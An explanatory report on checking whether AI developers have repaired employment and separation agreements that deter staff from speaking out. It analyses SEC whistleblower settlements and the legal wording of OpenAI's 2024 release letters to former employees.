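# Checking that AI developers have repaired employment agreements that deterred staff from speaking out

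## What deterrent clauses are and what repairing them involves

Companies ask employees to sign contracts when they join and often again when they leave. Under a separation agreement, the contract signed on leaving, the company usually pays severance, and in return the employee gives up legal claims and agrees to keep certain things confidential. Some contracts of both kinds also discourage the employee from reporting or talking about problems at the company. A term with that effect is a deterrent clause, whether or not a court would enforce it, and a current or former employee who signed a contract containing one is a signatory.

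Such clauses matter at AI developers because outsiders see little of how these companies build and test their systems. In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind's London laboratory protested against a contract clause that bars them for life from criticising the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one of them, who told the *Washington Post* that staff speaking out is often "the only way that people find out about the harms". OpenAI faced a similar dispute in 2024 and wrote to former employees to release them from such clauses.

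An employer found to have used a deterrent clause usually promises to remedy the problem. Its remediation is the steps it takes to undo the clause's effect on people who have already signed and to keep the clause out of new agreements.

### Three examples

These are invented, but companies have used wording close to each of them.

- *A lifetime ban on criticism.* "You will never make any statement, public or private, that could harm the Company's reputation."
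- *A waiver of whistleblower awards.* "You may report to any government agency, but you give up any money the agency offers you for doing so."
- *A declaration that no complaint exists.* "You confirm that you have not filed a complaint about the Company with any authority."

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the employer, sometimes with no time limit. Unlike defamation law, it covers true statements as well as false ones.

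The waiver leaves employees free to report, but it can still deter them by taking away a financial award. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays informants whose information leads to a successful case. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* puts the award at 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects. Someone who expects reporting to end their career may well base the decision on that payment. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), an order against the shoe retailer, reproduces a waiver that about 148 departing employees signed to get their severance. The waiver's first sentence expressly allowed them to file charges with the SEC, and the next took away any award, so an auditor who reads only the first sentence will pass a form that should fail.

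A declaration that the signer has made no reports puts pressure on people who have already made one. They must sign a false statement, reveal that they reported, or give up their severance. Judge Marrero (2021), in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al*, quoted a 2017 example in which investors settling a lawsuit confirmed that they had not communicated with regulators about the matter and would not do so.

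### How a clause deters when nobody enforces it

Employers often answer complaints about a clause by saying that they have never enforced it, or that no court would let them. The DeepMind employee whom Wilkins quoted said that even "if it's not enforceable", the purpose is "to basically intimidate people". The best evidence on whether unenforceable clauses still deter people comes from a different kind of term, the noncompete clause, in which a worker promises not to join a competitor.

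Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used data on 11,500 people in the US labour force and found that workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, whether or not their state enforces the clauses. This is a correlation, and firms that use noncompetes may differ in other ways. One likely mechanism is that workers misunderstand the law. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, showed that employees tend to believe even clearly unenforceable noncompetes bind them.

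*Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) reports a field experiment that avoids the problem of correlation. The researchers worked with a finance firm that made about 14,000 offers of short contracts to freelance recruiters. Recruiters were randomly assigned a contract with no noncompete, a conspicuous one on the first page, or one on page seven, where such clauses usually appear. The researchers required that nobody enforce the clauses. A competing firm then offered the recruiters work.

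At first the clause made no detectable difference. Many recruiters had barely seen it. Half of those who opened a contract with the clause on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. Then the first firm sent an exit message reminding workers of their obligations. After the reminder, recruiters who had been offered the conspicuous clause were 36% less likely to take the competitor's job than those offered no clause, and recruiters offered the page-seven clause were 52% less likely. Whether the recruiter's home jurisdiction enforces noncompetes made no meaningful difference.

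These were freelancers taking jobs on very small contracts, not staff criticising a former employer, so the percentages do not carry over, but the mechanism probably does. A clause can go unread for years and begin to deter people when something draws their attention to it. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), UK staff at DeepMind checked their contracts for the lifelong clause after two researchers resigned in October over the company's military work. An exit email that quotes the old clause can therefore deter people even if no lawyer is involved. A clumsy message about remediation might do the same if it reminds people of the clause and leaves them unsure whether it still binds them.

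### Why former staff are the hardest to reach

Former employees are harder to reach than current ones, who read company email, attend meetings and can ask the legal department questions. A former employee's work account closed on their final day, and the postal address the company has for them may be years old. They will not see a revised handbook or a post on the internal network. Exit agreements also affect them most, because these agreements govern what people do after leaving.

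Staff at young technology companies often take part of their pay in shares or rights to shares, and a private company commonly controls whether and when holders may sell. A former employee with a large holding therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the company even after it has removed the deterrent clause, and an auditor who looks only at the clause will miss this.

### The SEC rule and its limits

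Most of the experience with repairing deterrent clauses comes from one American rule, the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a). Congress created the SEC's award programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also forbids employers to retaliate against informants. The SEC (2011) then adopted the detailed rules, including Rule 21F-17(a), which have been in force since 12 August 2011. *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, the rule's text in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff directly about a suspected breach of securities law, including enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. It exempts certain agreements covering information from a lawyer's representation of a client.

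Rule 21F-17(a) binds a wide range of parties, but it protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. Suppose an engineer tells the SEC that her employer assured investors it had tested a model for dangerous abilities when it had not. That could be a securities violation, and a contract that impeded her report would break the rule. The rule would not protect her if she instead told a newspaper that the model is dangerous, or took her concern to an AI safety institute. A lifetime ban on public criticism can therefore comply with the rule, as long as it does not impede reports to the SEC.

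The SEC reads "person" literally when deciding who must obey the rule. In 2023 it charged Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, over an award waiver, and a regional director said in the SEC (2023) announcement that the prohibition binds both private and public companies. That reading matters for privately held AI developers. In the Collector's Coffee case, the defendants argued that the rule could not apply because the people they had silenced were investors, not employees. Marrero ruled against them, and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *In Case of First Impression, Federal Court Rules that Whistleblower Protections Extend* (2022) called this the first federal court decision on the point. One lawyer, Bishop, questions in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* whether the agency's authority extends as far as the rule's wording.

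There is also some doubt about whether an unused clause breaks the rule. The SEC says it does. It found a violation at Foot Locker while stating that it knew of no attempt to enforce the waiver and of nobody whom the waiver had kept from reporting. But Foot Locker settled, as companies in these cases nearly always do, and a settlement does not test the SEC's reading. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) even says that every such case has settled and no court has ruled. The Collector's Coffee decision shows that this is wrong, but it helps only a little with unused clauses, because the defendants there had banned contact with regulators outright, sued an investor for talking to the SEC and told other investors about the lawsuit. No court has yet decided whether an unenforced award waiver is enough to break the rule.

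### Four promises

Remediation consists of four promises by the employer: to release past signatories and tell them so, to change its templates, not to enforce the old clauses, and to describe all this truthfully in public. An employer can keep one promise and break another, so an auditor has to check each separately.

**Past signatories are released and told.** The company does this with a release letter, in which it gives up its rights under a clause the recipient has signed. A notice tells signatories what they are free to do, and may or may not also release them. To keep the promise, the company must find every signatory, give up its rights against each one, and get the news to them. Evidence that it has not done so could be a former employee who appears in payroll records but not on the mailing list, an email that bounced, or a letter that reassures the recipient without giving up any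 rights. Small differences in how the notification is described can matter. The SEC credited Monolith with "notifying former employees" who had signed, while the law firm Holland & Knight (2023) wrote that the company had notified them "or used reasonable efforts" to do so. Only 22 employees had signed, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2023), but under the second description some of them may still not have been told.

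**The company changes its templates.** A template is a standard form from which a company makes individual agreements, and a large employer has many. Foot Locker used different ones for layoffs, broader staff reductions and individual departures. It began removing its award waiver in March 2024 but overlooked some forms, and it was still issuing agreements with the waiver until June. A company has kept its promise only if it has removed the clause from every form in use, in every office, and has not reintroduced it in other words. One agreement signed after the announced date with the old clause in it is enough to show that the company broke the promise.

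**Old clauses are not enforced.** A company may leave a clause in the contract but issue a non-enforcement statement, saying that it does not or will not apply the clause. This is true only if the company never sues, sends warning letters, withholds payments or refuses share sales because a former employee spoke out. Evidence of enforcement might appear in a lawyer's letter, an email from human resources or the minutes of a committee that decides who may sell shares. This promise is the hardest to confirm, because confirming it means showing that something never happened. One such document can disprove it, but if a search finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

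**Public statements are true.** The auditor dates each of the company's statements and compares it with what the company had done by then. "We have released everyone" is false if the mailing list was incomplete that day. A statement can also be accurate but misleading. International Business Times UK reported that Google told reporters new DeepMind hires would no longer face restrictions after they leave, while existing contracts stay as they are. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), a weaker source, adds that Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees. If both accounts are right, Google has changed a template and said it does not enforce the old clause, but has released nobody. A researcher who signed the old contract still has the clause in it and depends on Google continuing not to enforce it.

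### A step taken and a step that worked

Most records in this field show that a company took a step, such as approving a new form or posting 400 letters. They do not show that the letters changed what anyone felt free to say. A postal receipt proves delivery, but showing that recipients opened the letter, understood it and believed it requires other evidence, mostly from the recipients themselves.

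Research on noncompetes is consistent with the common-sense view that releasing workers from a clause does more than telling them it probably never bound them. Prescott and Starr ran an experiment in which they told employees whether their noncompete was enforceable. The information changed what employees believed and what they said they would do, but an unenforceable clause still seemed to affect their decision about a new job. At the end of an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, the firm released some randomly chosen workers from their noncompetes early. Those workers were 20% more likely to apply for a competitor's opening than workers still under the clause. The two studies differ too much to compare the effects directly.

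Cowgill and colleagues also tested an objection that employers sometimes raise, that release will lead to leaks. Every contract in their experiment kept an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and dropping the noncompete produced no detectable rise in the sharing of the firm's confidential résumés. The result is only suggestive for AI developers, whose secrets are more valuable than résumés, but it shows that a company can drop a noncompete and keep a confidentiality agreement.

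The number of former employees who speak out afterwards is a poor measure of success, because some may have no criticism to make and others may stay silent because of friendships, shares or hopes of a future job. An auditor can instead find out whether people know they are free to speak and believe it.

### What an audit is and who can do one

In an audit, someone compares a claim with evidence, using a standard fixed in advance, and reports the result to people who could not check the claim themselves. The claim here might be "we released all former employees who signed the 2023 exit agreement". The evidence would include the signed agreements, a list of the employees who left, the letters sent to them and the delivery records. The standard settles questions such as whether an unopened email counts as telling someone.

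In the SEC's cases, much of the checking relies on the company's own statements. A company that settles may give an undertaking, which is a promise to the regulator to take a specific step, and later a certification, which is a signed statement that it has done so. An auditor can go further and seek a confirmation, which is an answer obtained directly from a recipient. A confirmation is stronger evidence because the company cannot select or edit it.

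Checking whether a company sent the letters it promised does not require a professional licence, as auditing its financial accounts generally does. The job could go to the company's internal audit department, an outside law or accounting firm, a regulator, or a non-profit organisation that former staff trust. These differ in what they can see and whom they answer to. An internal auditor can open the personnel files but reports to the people who wrote the clause, while a non-profit may hear frankly from former employees but never see the files. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a policy of "trust but verify" towards AI developers, with whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation among its main instruments. An outside audit of a company's promises to its former staff would combine the two.

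## What SEC settlements have required and how compliance was shown

Companies that settled with the SEC over a deterrent clause have often agreed to write to the people who signed it, and to show the SEC that they had. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024, later updated), a web page, lists 34 actions against companies and individuals for impeding reports, from April 2015 to January 2025. Not every such case led to letters, and the 2026 Foot Locker order required none. The orders that did require letters are public and precise, so a company's lawyers can copy their terms. Someone checking an AI developer's remediation needs to know that these terms require less than a quick reading suggests.

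### The model undertaking

The engineering contractor KBR was the first company to settle. In internal investigations of complaints, it had witnesses sign a confidentiality statement before their interviews. The statement barred them from discussing the interview or its subject without the law department's permission and warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) acknowledges that the SEC knew of no one whom the statement had kept from reporting to the agency, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. The SEC still found that the wording alone was a violation. KBR paid $130,000 and added a sentence to the form telling witnesses that they could report to any government agency without permission.

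That dealt with future witnesses. For past ones, KBR undertook to "make reasonable efforts to contact" employees in the United States who had signed the statement since 21 August 2011. It would give each of them a copy of the order and a statement that they did not need the general counsel's permission to report possible violations of federal law to a government agency. KBR would then certify to the SEC in writing that it had done this.

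The SEC reused this structure in later settlements:

- BlueLinx, a distributor of building products, had made departing staff give up whistleblower awards and tell its lawyers before disclosing confidential information that the law required them to disclose. It paid $265,000, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016).
- NeuStar, a telecommunications data company, had used a non-disparagement clause that named the SEC among the bodies to which former staff could not criticise it. The SEC's *In the Matter of NeuStar, Inc* (2016) set the penalty at $180,000.
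- The asset manager BlackRock had used an award waiver and paid $340,000 under the SEC's *In the Matter of BlackRock, Inc* (2017).

The SEC (2016) announced that the insurer Health Net had agreed to notify former employees and certify that it had done so. Simpson Thacher (2016), a law firm, reported a $340,000 penalty in the case.

### Who had to be contacted

KBR's notice period began on 21 August 2011, nine days after Rule 21F-17(a) took effect. Covington's *SEC Order May Impact Employee Confidentiality Obligations* (2015), published on the day of the settlement, said it was unclear what significance, if any, the later date had. It may have been a mistake, since the BlueLinx and NeuStar notice periods start on 12 August. As a result, KBR had no duty to contact a witness who signed on 15 August 2011, although the rule already protected that person.

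A larger gap affects people who signed before the rule existed. NeuStar used its clause from about 2008, so more than three years' worth of departing staff fell outside the notice, even though the clause still bound them after August 2011. A regulator has a reason to exclude them, because having someone sign such a clause in 2009 did not break a rule that took effect in 2011. An AI developer that promises to release all its former employees has no such reason, so an auditor should begin with the oldest agreement that still binds anybody.

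The end date of a notice period can also leave people out. NeuStar changed its form on "approximately" 21 May 2015, but its notice period ended on exactly that day. If an office kept using the old form for another week, the people who signed it then were bound by the clause but not entitled to a letter.

An auditor can also miscount the people inside the period. BlueLinx undertook to contact every former employee who had signed any of its severance agreements since August 2011. About 160 employees had signed agreements containing the clauses that the company added or rewrote in mid-2013, and about 18 had signed earlier agreements with a confidentiality clause. But until mid-2013 most departing staff below management level signed a letter agreement with no confidentiality clause, and BlueLinx owed them a notice too. So 178 letters would not prove that the mailing was complete, and the order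 does not give the full number.

It is unclear whether KBR had to write to people who had left. Its undertaking refers to "KBR employees in the United States", while those of BlueLinx, NeuStar and BlackRock refer to "former employees". Witnesses in an internal investigation are usually still on the staff when they sign, but some of those who signed in 2011 had surely left by 2015. In *Update on SEC Confidentiality Agreement*, KBR's chief executive, Stuart Bradie, told all employees that "any current or former" employee who had signed any confidentiality agreement with the company could report to any agency without telling KBR. He did not describe his letter as the notice that the SEC had required. A letter to all employees would not have gone to those who had left, though they could have found it on the company's website.

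The restriction to the United States would matter more at an AI developer with staff in several countries. The developer could comply fully with an undertaking like KBR's without notifying a researcher in London who had signed the same form.

### What the notice had to contain

KBR had to supply a copy of the order. BlueLinx, NeuStar and BlackRock could instead send a link, with a paper copy for anyone who asked. Sending a link costs less, but it works only if the recipient clicks on it and the page is still online.

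Unlike a reassuring letter alone, the order lets recipients read a regulator's finding that the clause broke a federal rule, so they need not take the company's word for it. However, the order is several pages of legal text with the old clause quoted in the middle. Someone who skims it might remember the clause better than the finding, so the company's own short statement is important.

The SEC fitted that statement to the violation in each case. BlueLinx had to tell former staff that it did not prohibit them from giving information to the SEC without notifying the company, or from accepting an award. BlackRock's statement had to mention only the award, because that was all its clause had taken away.

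The fit was much worse at NeuStar. Its clause covered communications with journalists, investors, customers and suppliers as well as a long list of regulators, and a former employee who broke it would forfeit all but $100 of their severance. This was also one of the few cases in which the SEC found that a clause had deterred someone, impeding at least one former employee from communicating with the agency. Yet the notice had to say only that NeuStar did not prohibit former staff from taking concerns about possible violations to the SEC. NeuStar removed the reference to regulators from its new template and added a right to contact federal agencies, but kept the rest of the ban.

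A former NeuStar engineer who received the notice could therefore write to the SEC safely but would still risk their severance by talking to a reporter. This rule gave the SEC no power to ask for more. An AI developer that copied the NeuStar notice could leave a lifetime ban on public criticism in force and truthfully say it had used wording the SEC accepted.

None of these four orders requires the company to give up its rights under the old contracts. BlueLinx, NeuStar and BlackRock had to state what they do "not prohibit", and KBR had to state what it does "not require". These statements describe the company's position on the day it writes, so a letter that contains no more than the order requires informs recipients of that position but does not release them from the old terms.

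### What "reasonable efforts" means

A company that agrees to make reasonable efforts to contact former employees can keep that promise without reaching all of them. This standard is sensible in itself, since a company that guaranteed contact with every former employee would almost certainly fail.

The SEC did not define the phrase in any of the four orders. It set no minimum number of attempts or method of contact, and did not say what share of signatories the company had to reach or what to do about returned letters. BlueLinx, NeuStar and BlackRock had 60 days to make their efforts, while KBR had no deadline.

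Suppose a company has 200 signatories and emails each of them once, at the personal address in its files. Seventy emails bounce, and the company stops. It has tried to contact everyone, but it would struggle to call its efforts reasonable, because it also holds postal addresses for tax purposes and has not used them. Suppose instead that it posts letters to those 70 people, searches for new addresses when letters come back, and gives up on 12 of them. Few would say it should have done more. An honest company and an honest critic could disagree about much of the conduct between these two cases.

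Whether an effort to contact signatories is reasonable also depends on how many there are. Monolith had only 22, and one person could have tried phoning them all in a day or two, while BlackRock had 1,067. A single mass email might be a fair first step for BlackRock but a poor effort from Monolith.

An auditor can avoid much of this argument by agreeing on a standard with the company before looking at the records. They might agree, for instance, that the company will try to contact each signatory twice, by different methods, and will search for a new address if both attempts fail. The auditor can then report for how many people the company met the standard and how many people it never reached. A company should not announce that it contacted everyone if its evidence shows only that it tried.

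### What the company sends back to the SEC

The certification clause is nearly identical in all four orders. The company must provide "written evidence of compliance in the form of a narrative", with "exhibits sufficient to demonstrate compliance". It sends these materials to a named SEC official within 60 days of completing the required work. SEC staff may make "reasonable requests for further evidence", and the company agrees to meet them.

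BlueLinx, which settled on 10 August 2016, had to contact former staff by 9 October and certify that it had done so by 8 December at the latest. KBR had 60 days to certify after it finished contacting people, but it had no deadline for finishing, so the order set no date by which the SEC would receive the certification.

The company chooses the exhibits. A careful company might attach the list of signatories, an explanation of how it compiled the list, the text of the letter, and a log showing what happened to each copy. Another might attach a sample letter and a human resources manager's statement that the letters were sent. The orders do not define which of these is "sufficient", so the SEC official who reviews the exhibits decides whether to ask for more.

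Even a thin package lets SEC staff compare the letter with the agreed wording and check its date against the deadline. The company also has a strong reason not to invent a mailing, because knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime. An honest mistake is more likely. BlueLinx had five forms of severance agreement, including a "Separation Agreement", a "Release Agreement" and a letter. A human resources department that searched its files for only one of those titles would miss people who had signed under another, and the officer who certified the result would believe it was complete. Exhibits drawn from that list would not reveal the omission. Someone would have to compare the list with a separate record, such as severance payments, and the orders leave it to SEC staff to request one.

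The certification is even weaker evidence of what happened after the letters went out. A company can satisfy the certification requirement without asking any recipient whether they received or understood the letter. The orders do not require outside review or publication of the package, so former staff cannot easily learn that the company left them off the list. An AI developer that fixes its clauses without a settlement has no regulator to certify to, so an independent check would have to take the regulator's place.

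The SEC ordered NeuStar to "comply with the undertakings" it had given. In the KBR, BlueLinx and BlackRock orders, the SEC wrote that it had considered the undertakings when it decided to accept the settlement, but it did not order the companies to carry them out. It ordered them to stop violating the rule and pay the penalty. If NeuStar had sent no letters, it would therefore have disobeyed an order, while BlackRock would have broken a promise on which its settlement rested. The SEC would probably have had some remedy in either case, but its position against NeuStar was clearer.

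As the SEC explains, only the agency can bring an action under Rule 21F-17(a), so former employees cannot use the rule to enforce these requirements themselves. Someone who never received a promised letter can send the SEC a tip and a copy of the agreement, if they know that the company owed them a letter.

### Companies that acted before settling

Some companies start correcting the problem before or during an SEC investigation, and the SEC takes this into account. BlackRock removed its award waiver on 31 March 2016 during a routine review, before SEC staff had contacted it. The SEC gave it credit for that and for training its current staff every year on their right to report. These steps did not notify the 1,067 people who had already signed that the company no longer stood by the waiver. The SEC also required BlackRock to write to them and provide the usual certification.

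Monolith went further, rewriting its separation agreement before it settled in September 2023 and starting to notify the people who had signed the old one between February 2020 and March 2023. The SEC had first contacted the company that April, according to Kernisky and Magee (2023), in *SEC Settlements Over Whistleblower Protections Pile Up*. The SEC said it took the notices into account when it set the $225,000 penalty.

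CBRE, a commercial real estate company that paid $375,000, carried out the most extensive remediation. It had required departing staff to declare that they had filed no complaint against it with any court or agency. In 2015 it added a sentence saying that the agreement did not prohibit them from filing a charge with the SEC and other agencies. JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions* quotes the SEC as saying that this did not cure the problem because the new sentence covered only future complaints, so anyone who had already complained still had to deny it to get their severance.

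Curriden (2023), in *SEC Charges, Settles with CBRE*, quotes the SEC's finding that CBRE revised all its US release agreements within about a month of learning of the investigation and began reviewing some 300 templates in 54 countries. CBRE also wrote to the former employees who had signed the release in 2021 and 2022. Perry (2023), in *SEC settles with CBRE over whistleblower protection rule*, reported from the order that there were at least 884 of them.

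However, CBRE had used the release since 2011 (SEC, 2023). None of the published accounts mentions a notice to anyone who signed before 2021 or explains why CBRE stopped there. If people signed at the same rate in earlier years, about 442 a year, roughly 4,000 more would have signed between August 2011 and the end of 2020. The true figure could be quite different, since the number of people leaving with severance varies from year to year, but these earlier signers almost certainly outnumbered the people CBRE notified. They included everyone who signed before the 2015 addition, when the release lacked the sentence allowing future reports.

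The SEC praised CBRE's "swift and far-reaching remediation". That was a fair description of how CBRE fixed its templates, but its search for past signatories covered only two of the roughly eleven years in which it used the agreements. This is easy to miss in the SEC's announcement, which gives the years of use in one paragraph and the number of people contacted in the next. An auditor should always compare the two. The investment firm D. E. Shaw, which settled ten days after CBRE, avoided the problem by writing to all its former employees, whether or not they had signed a release.

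The table sets out the main terms of the six settlements.

| Company | Known signatories | Clause in use | Period the notice covered | Required or voluntary | Proof demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBR (2015) | No figure in the order | Before August 2011 to 2015 | From 21 August 2011, US only | Required | Certification |
| BlueLinx (2016) | About 160, plus about 18 on earlier forms | Before August 2011 to August 2016 | From 12 August 2011, all severance agreements | Required | Certification |
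| NeuStar (2016) | At least 246 since August 2011 | About 2008 to May 2015 | 12 August 2011 to 21 May 2015 | Required | Certification |
| BlackRock (2017) | 1,067 | October 2011 to March 2016 | The whole period of use | Required | Certification |
| Monolith (2023) | 22 | February 2020 to March 2023 | The whole period of use | Voluntary, credited | None reported |
| CBRE (2023) | At least 884 in 2021 and 2022 | 2011 to 2022 | 2021 and 2022 | Voluntary, credited | None reported |

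It is hard to say whether a voluntary notice deserves more or less trust than a required one. Commentaries on the Monolith and CBRE settlements mention no certification. But SEC staff were still investigating when those companies wrote to former employees, and could ask to see the letters before agreeing to a penalty. A company that wants credit has good reason to answer such requests fully. Outsiders see only a sentence or two in a settled order, whose terms the company has negotiated with the SEC.

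The size of the penalties gives companies little reason to hide signatories from the SEC. Monolith paid $225,000 with 22 signatories, and BlackRock paid $340,000 with almost fifty times as many. If a company's list is short, the cause is more likely to be poor records or a narrow date range than an attempt to reduce the fine.

### What is known about results

After a decade of these settlements, there is very little public evidence of how the mailings went. None of the orders and commentaries discussed here gives the number of letters returned, people a company tried to reach again, or people who replied. The certifications may contain some of these figures, but they went to SEC staff.

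CBRE is the only company for which there is a count of people contacted. Griffith, Notestine and Thorn wrote in *SEC Continues to Attack Non-Disclosure Agreements and Personnel Policy Provisions* that it "identified, contacted, and communicated with" more than 880 former employees, while the SEC's announcement says it communicated with more than 800. JD Supra reports that 884 were notified, the same number known to have signed. That figure seems more likely to count letters sent than people reached, because CBRE would have had to reach every signer, including people who had left up to two years earlier and since moved house.

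## What a release letter must say to free the person who signed

A company that wants to free people who signed has to use stronger words than those in the notices the SEC required. "We do not intend to enforce this clause", "we will not enforce it" and "we release you from it" differ a great deal in law, though they may sound much the same to someone reading an email from a former employer. OpenAI did not use the same words for everyone when it wrote to its former staff in May 2024.

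### From a reminder to a release

Suppose an engineer signed a lifetime non-disparagement clause in 2022 and now receives a letter about it. She wants to publish an article criticising the company.

The weakest letter only restates rights she already had, such as the right to report a crime to the authorities. This helps if she did not know about them, but it does not free her to publish her article.

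The company might instead say that it does not currently intend to enforce the clause. Even if sincere, such a statement is usually not a promise. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, counts words as a promise only if they justify the listener in believing that the speaker has made a commitment (section 2). New managers, or a company that bought the business, could later decide to enforce the clause.

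"We will not enforce the clause" is a promise, but courts do not enforce every promise. They ordinarily require the person who receives it to have given something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration, and the engineer gave nothing for a letter she didn't request. Section 90 of the *Restatement* can still make the promise binding if she relied on it, the company should have expected her to, and injustice would otherwise follow. If she publishes her article because of the letter, she should therefore have a good defence against a lawsuit over the article. Her position is weaker if the company withdraws its promise before she publishes.

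With a waiver, the company voluntarily gives up a right it knows it has. A waiver doesn't need her signature or anything in exchange, but the company may be able to withdraw it for the future. Section 84 of the *Restatement*, which covers waived conditions, often allows this if the company gives notice before the other person has relied on the waiver. A court might treat a waived clause the same way.

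A release ends the obligation itself, so the company has nothing left to enforce and cannot revive the clause without the signer's agreement. American courts traditionally required something in exchange for a release, but section 1541 of California's Civil Code removes that requirement for written releases.

The company could also ask her to sign an amendment that deletes the clause. With both signatures, there would be no argument about whether the company followed the contract's rules for changing it. But an amendment frees only the people who sign and return it, so former staff who have moved, or who distrust any new document from the company, stay bound. The best approach is probably a written release that takes effect without a reply, with an amendment for anyone who wants one.

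| Instrument | Can the company withdraw it? | Does it bind a successor? | Recipient's signature needed? | Something in exchange needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of rights | Nothing to withdraw, since the rights come from the law | Not applicable | No | No |
| Statement of intention | Yes | No | No | No |
| Promise not to enforce | Yes, unless the recipient gave something for it or relied on it | Usually, if it bound the company | No | Yes, or reliance |
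| Waiver | Often, for future conduct | Usually, until withdrawn | No | No |
| Release | No | Yes | No | Not in California, if written |
| Signed amendment | Only if both sides agree | Yes | Yes | Usually |

These are general rules, and a court would also look at the rest of the letter and the circumstances. A company cannot give up the rights of another company in its group, whichever instrument it uses, unless that other company joins in or has authorised it to act.

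### The contract that OpenAI's letter had to undo

The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff consisted of a letter and a contract called a General Release, which released only the company. The employee gave up legal claims against OpenAI and took on several duties, and in return kept any vested units, OpenAI's equivalent of shares that the employee had already earned.

Under the non-disparagement clause in paragraph 14, the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The clause had no end date and also protected OpenAI's officers, investors and affiliates. In the same paragraph, the employee agreed not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers, investors and others.

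Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. Paragraph 11 let OpenAI claim damages for a breach, take back the units and recover its legal fees.

The units came from a separate company, Aestas Management Company, under its own contracts with staff. Those contracts required departing employees to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units, but the General Release gave them only seven days to sign before it became void.

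Three other terms would affect a later release letter. Paragraph 23 applied California law, which helps the recipient of a written release. Paragraph 19 required both parties to sign any amendment. It also provided that waiving one provision would not waive another unless the waiver expressly stated otherwise, so a letter that dealt only with disparagement would leave the secrecy clause in force.

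### "Will not cancel any vested units"

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI sent former employees a message. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company told them it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the agreement.

This was probably the most important sentence for many recipients. The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now* quotes Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". The sentence covers both people who signed and people who refused, and "will not" is worded as a promise.

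Which company made the promise is less clear. In the General Release, "OpenAI" means OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the company that employed the staff. If the word had the same meaning in the May message, the promise did not come from Aestas, which had issued the units. *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) noted that the incorporation documents contained "extraordinary clawback provisions", and a letter from the employer does not amend another company's documents. A former employee could reasonably reply that OpenAI OpCo's exit letter had announced a decision by Aestas's manager, so it would be awkward for the group to argue later that one company could not speak for the other. Still, a line of text and a signature on behalf of Aestas would have removed the doubt.

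The word "cancel" may also be too narrow. Mowshowitz pointed out that the message did not mention OpenAI's claimed right to buy units back at a "fair market value" that the company officially put at zero. It also did not mention the company's control over who could sell units.

### "Does not intend to enforce" and "is releasing you"

Former employees compared their messages in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post that asked people free of the clause to say so publicly. The wording differed in important ways.

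In one version, OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". This covers the whole General Release, including the secrecy clause, but only states an intention.

In another, OpenAI wrote that it was "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision within any such agreement". (A non-solicitation provision is usually a promise not to recruit the company's staff or approach its customers.) These words end the named obligations but leave the rest of the contract unchanged. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, said OpenAI told her by email that it would release her from those provisions in the General Release, but that it "does not intend to enforce" similar provisions in other documents she had signed.

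Depending on the version, a release letter could give its recipient broad protection in weak wording or narrower protection in strong wording. An auditor who reads only one sample letter would miss this difference, so auditors should ask for every version and the number of people who received each.

Barnes doubted the legal status of her email because the contract required both parties to sign any change. Mowshowitz thought the company's statement was not binding without a new agreement, since former staff had given nothing in exchange for it and its author may not have had the authority to make it. He added that a company that does not "intend" to enforce a clause can later decide to enforce it.

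These objections are strong against the wording "does not intend to enforce" but weaker against "is releasing you". California does not require anything in exchange for a written release. A release is arguably not an amendment, because the company is giving up a right and asking nothing new of the employee. Paragraph 19 deals with waivers separately and does not require two signatures for one. A former employee whose letter said "is releasing you" would probably win, and one whose letter said "does not intend to enforce" could still point to OpenAI's public statement that it would release people.

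But someone with a good chance of winning a dispute may still not speak. The General Release sends disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco, where each side pays half the costs and the loser generally pays the winner's legal fees. Clear wording in the release letter therefore matters a great deal to an individual facing a large company.

### Clauses the letter may have missed

A release from "non-disparagement and non-solicitation" might not cover the promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships. Paragraph 11 refers to "non-solicitation obligations set forth in this Agreement", but the contract has no clause with that title, and the promise not to interfere is the closest thing to one. The post interprets that promise as a ban on almost anything that could harm the business. If that is right, an article that frightened investors might breach it, and the release might not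 help. Hilton argued that the promise was meant only to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships, which would make it a non-solicitation clause that the release covers. OpenAI could have settled the question by naming paragraph 14 in the release.

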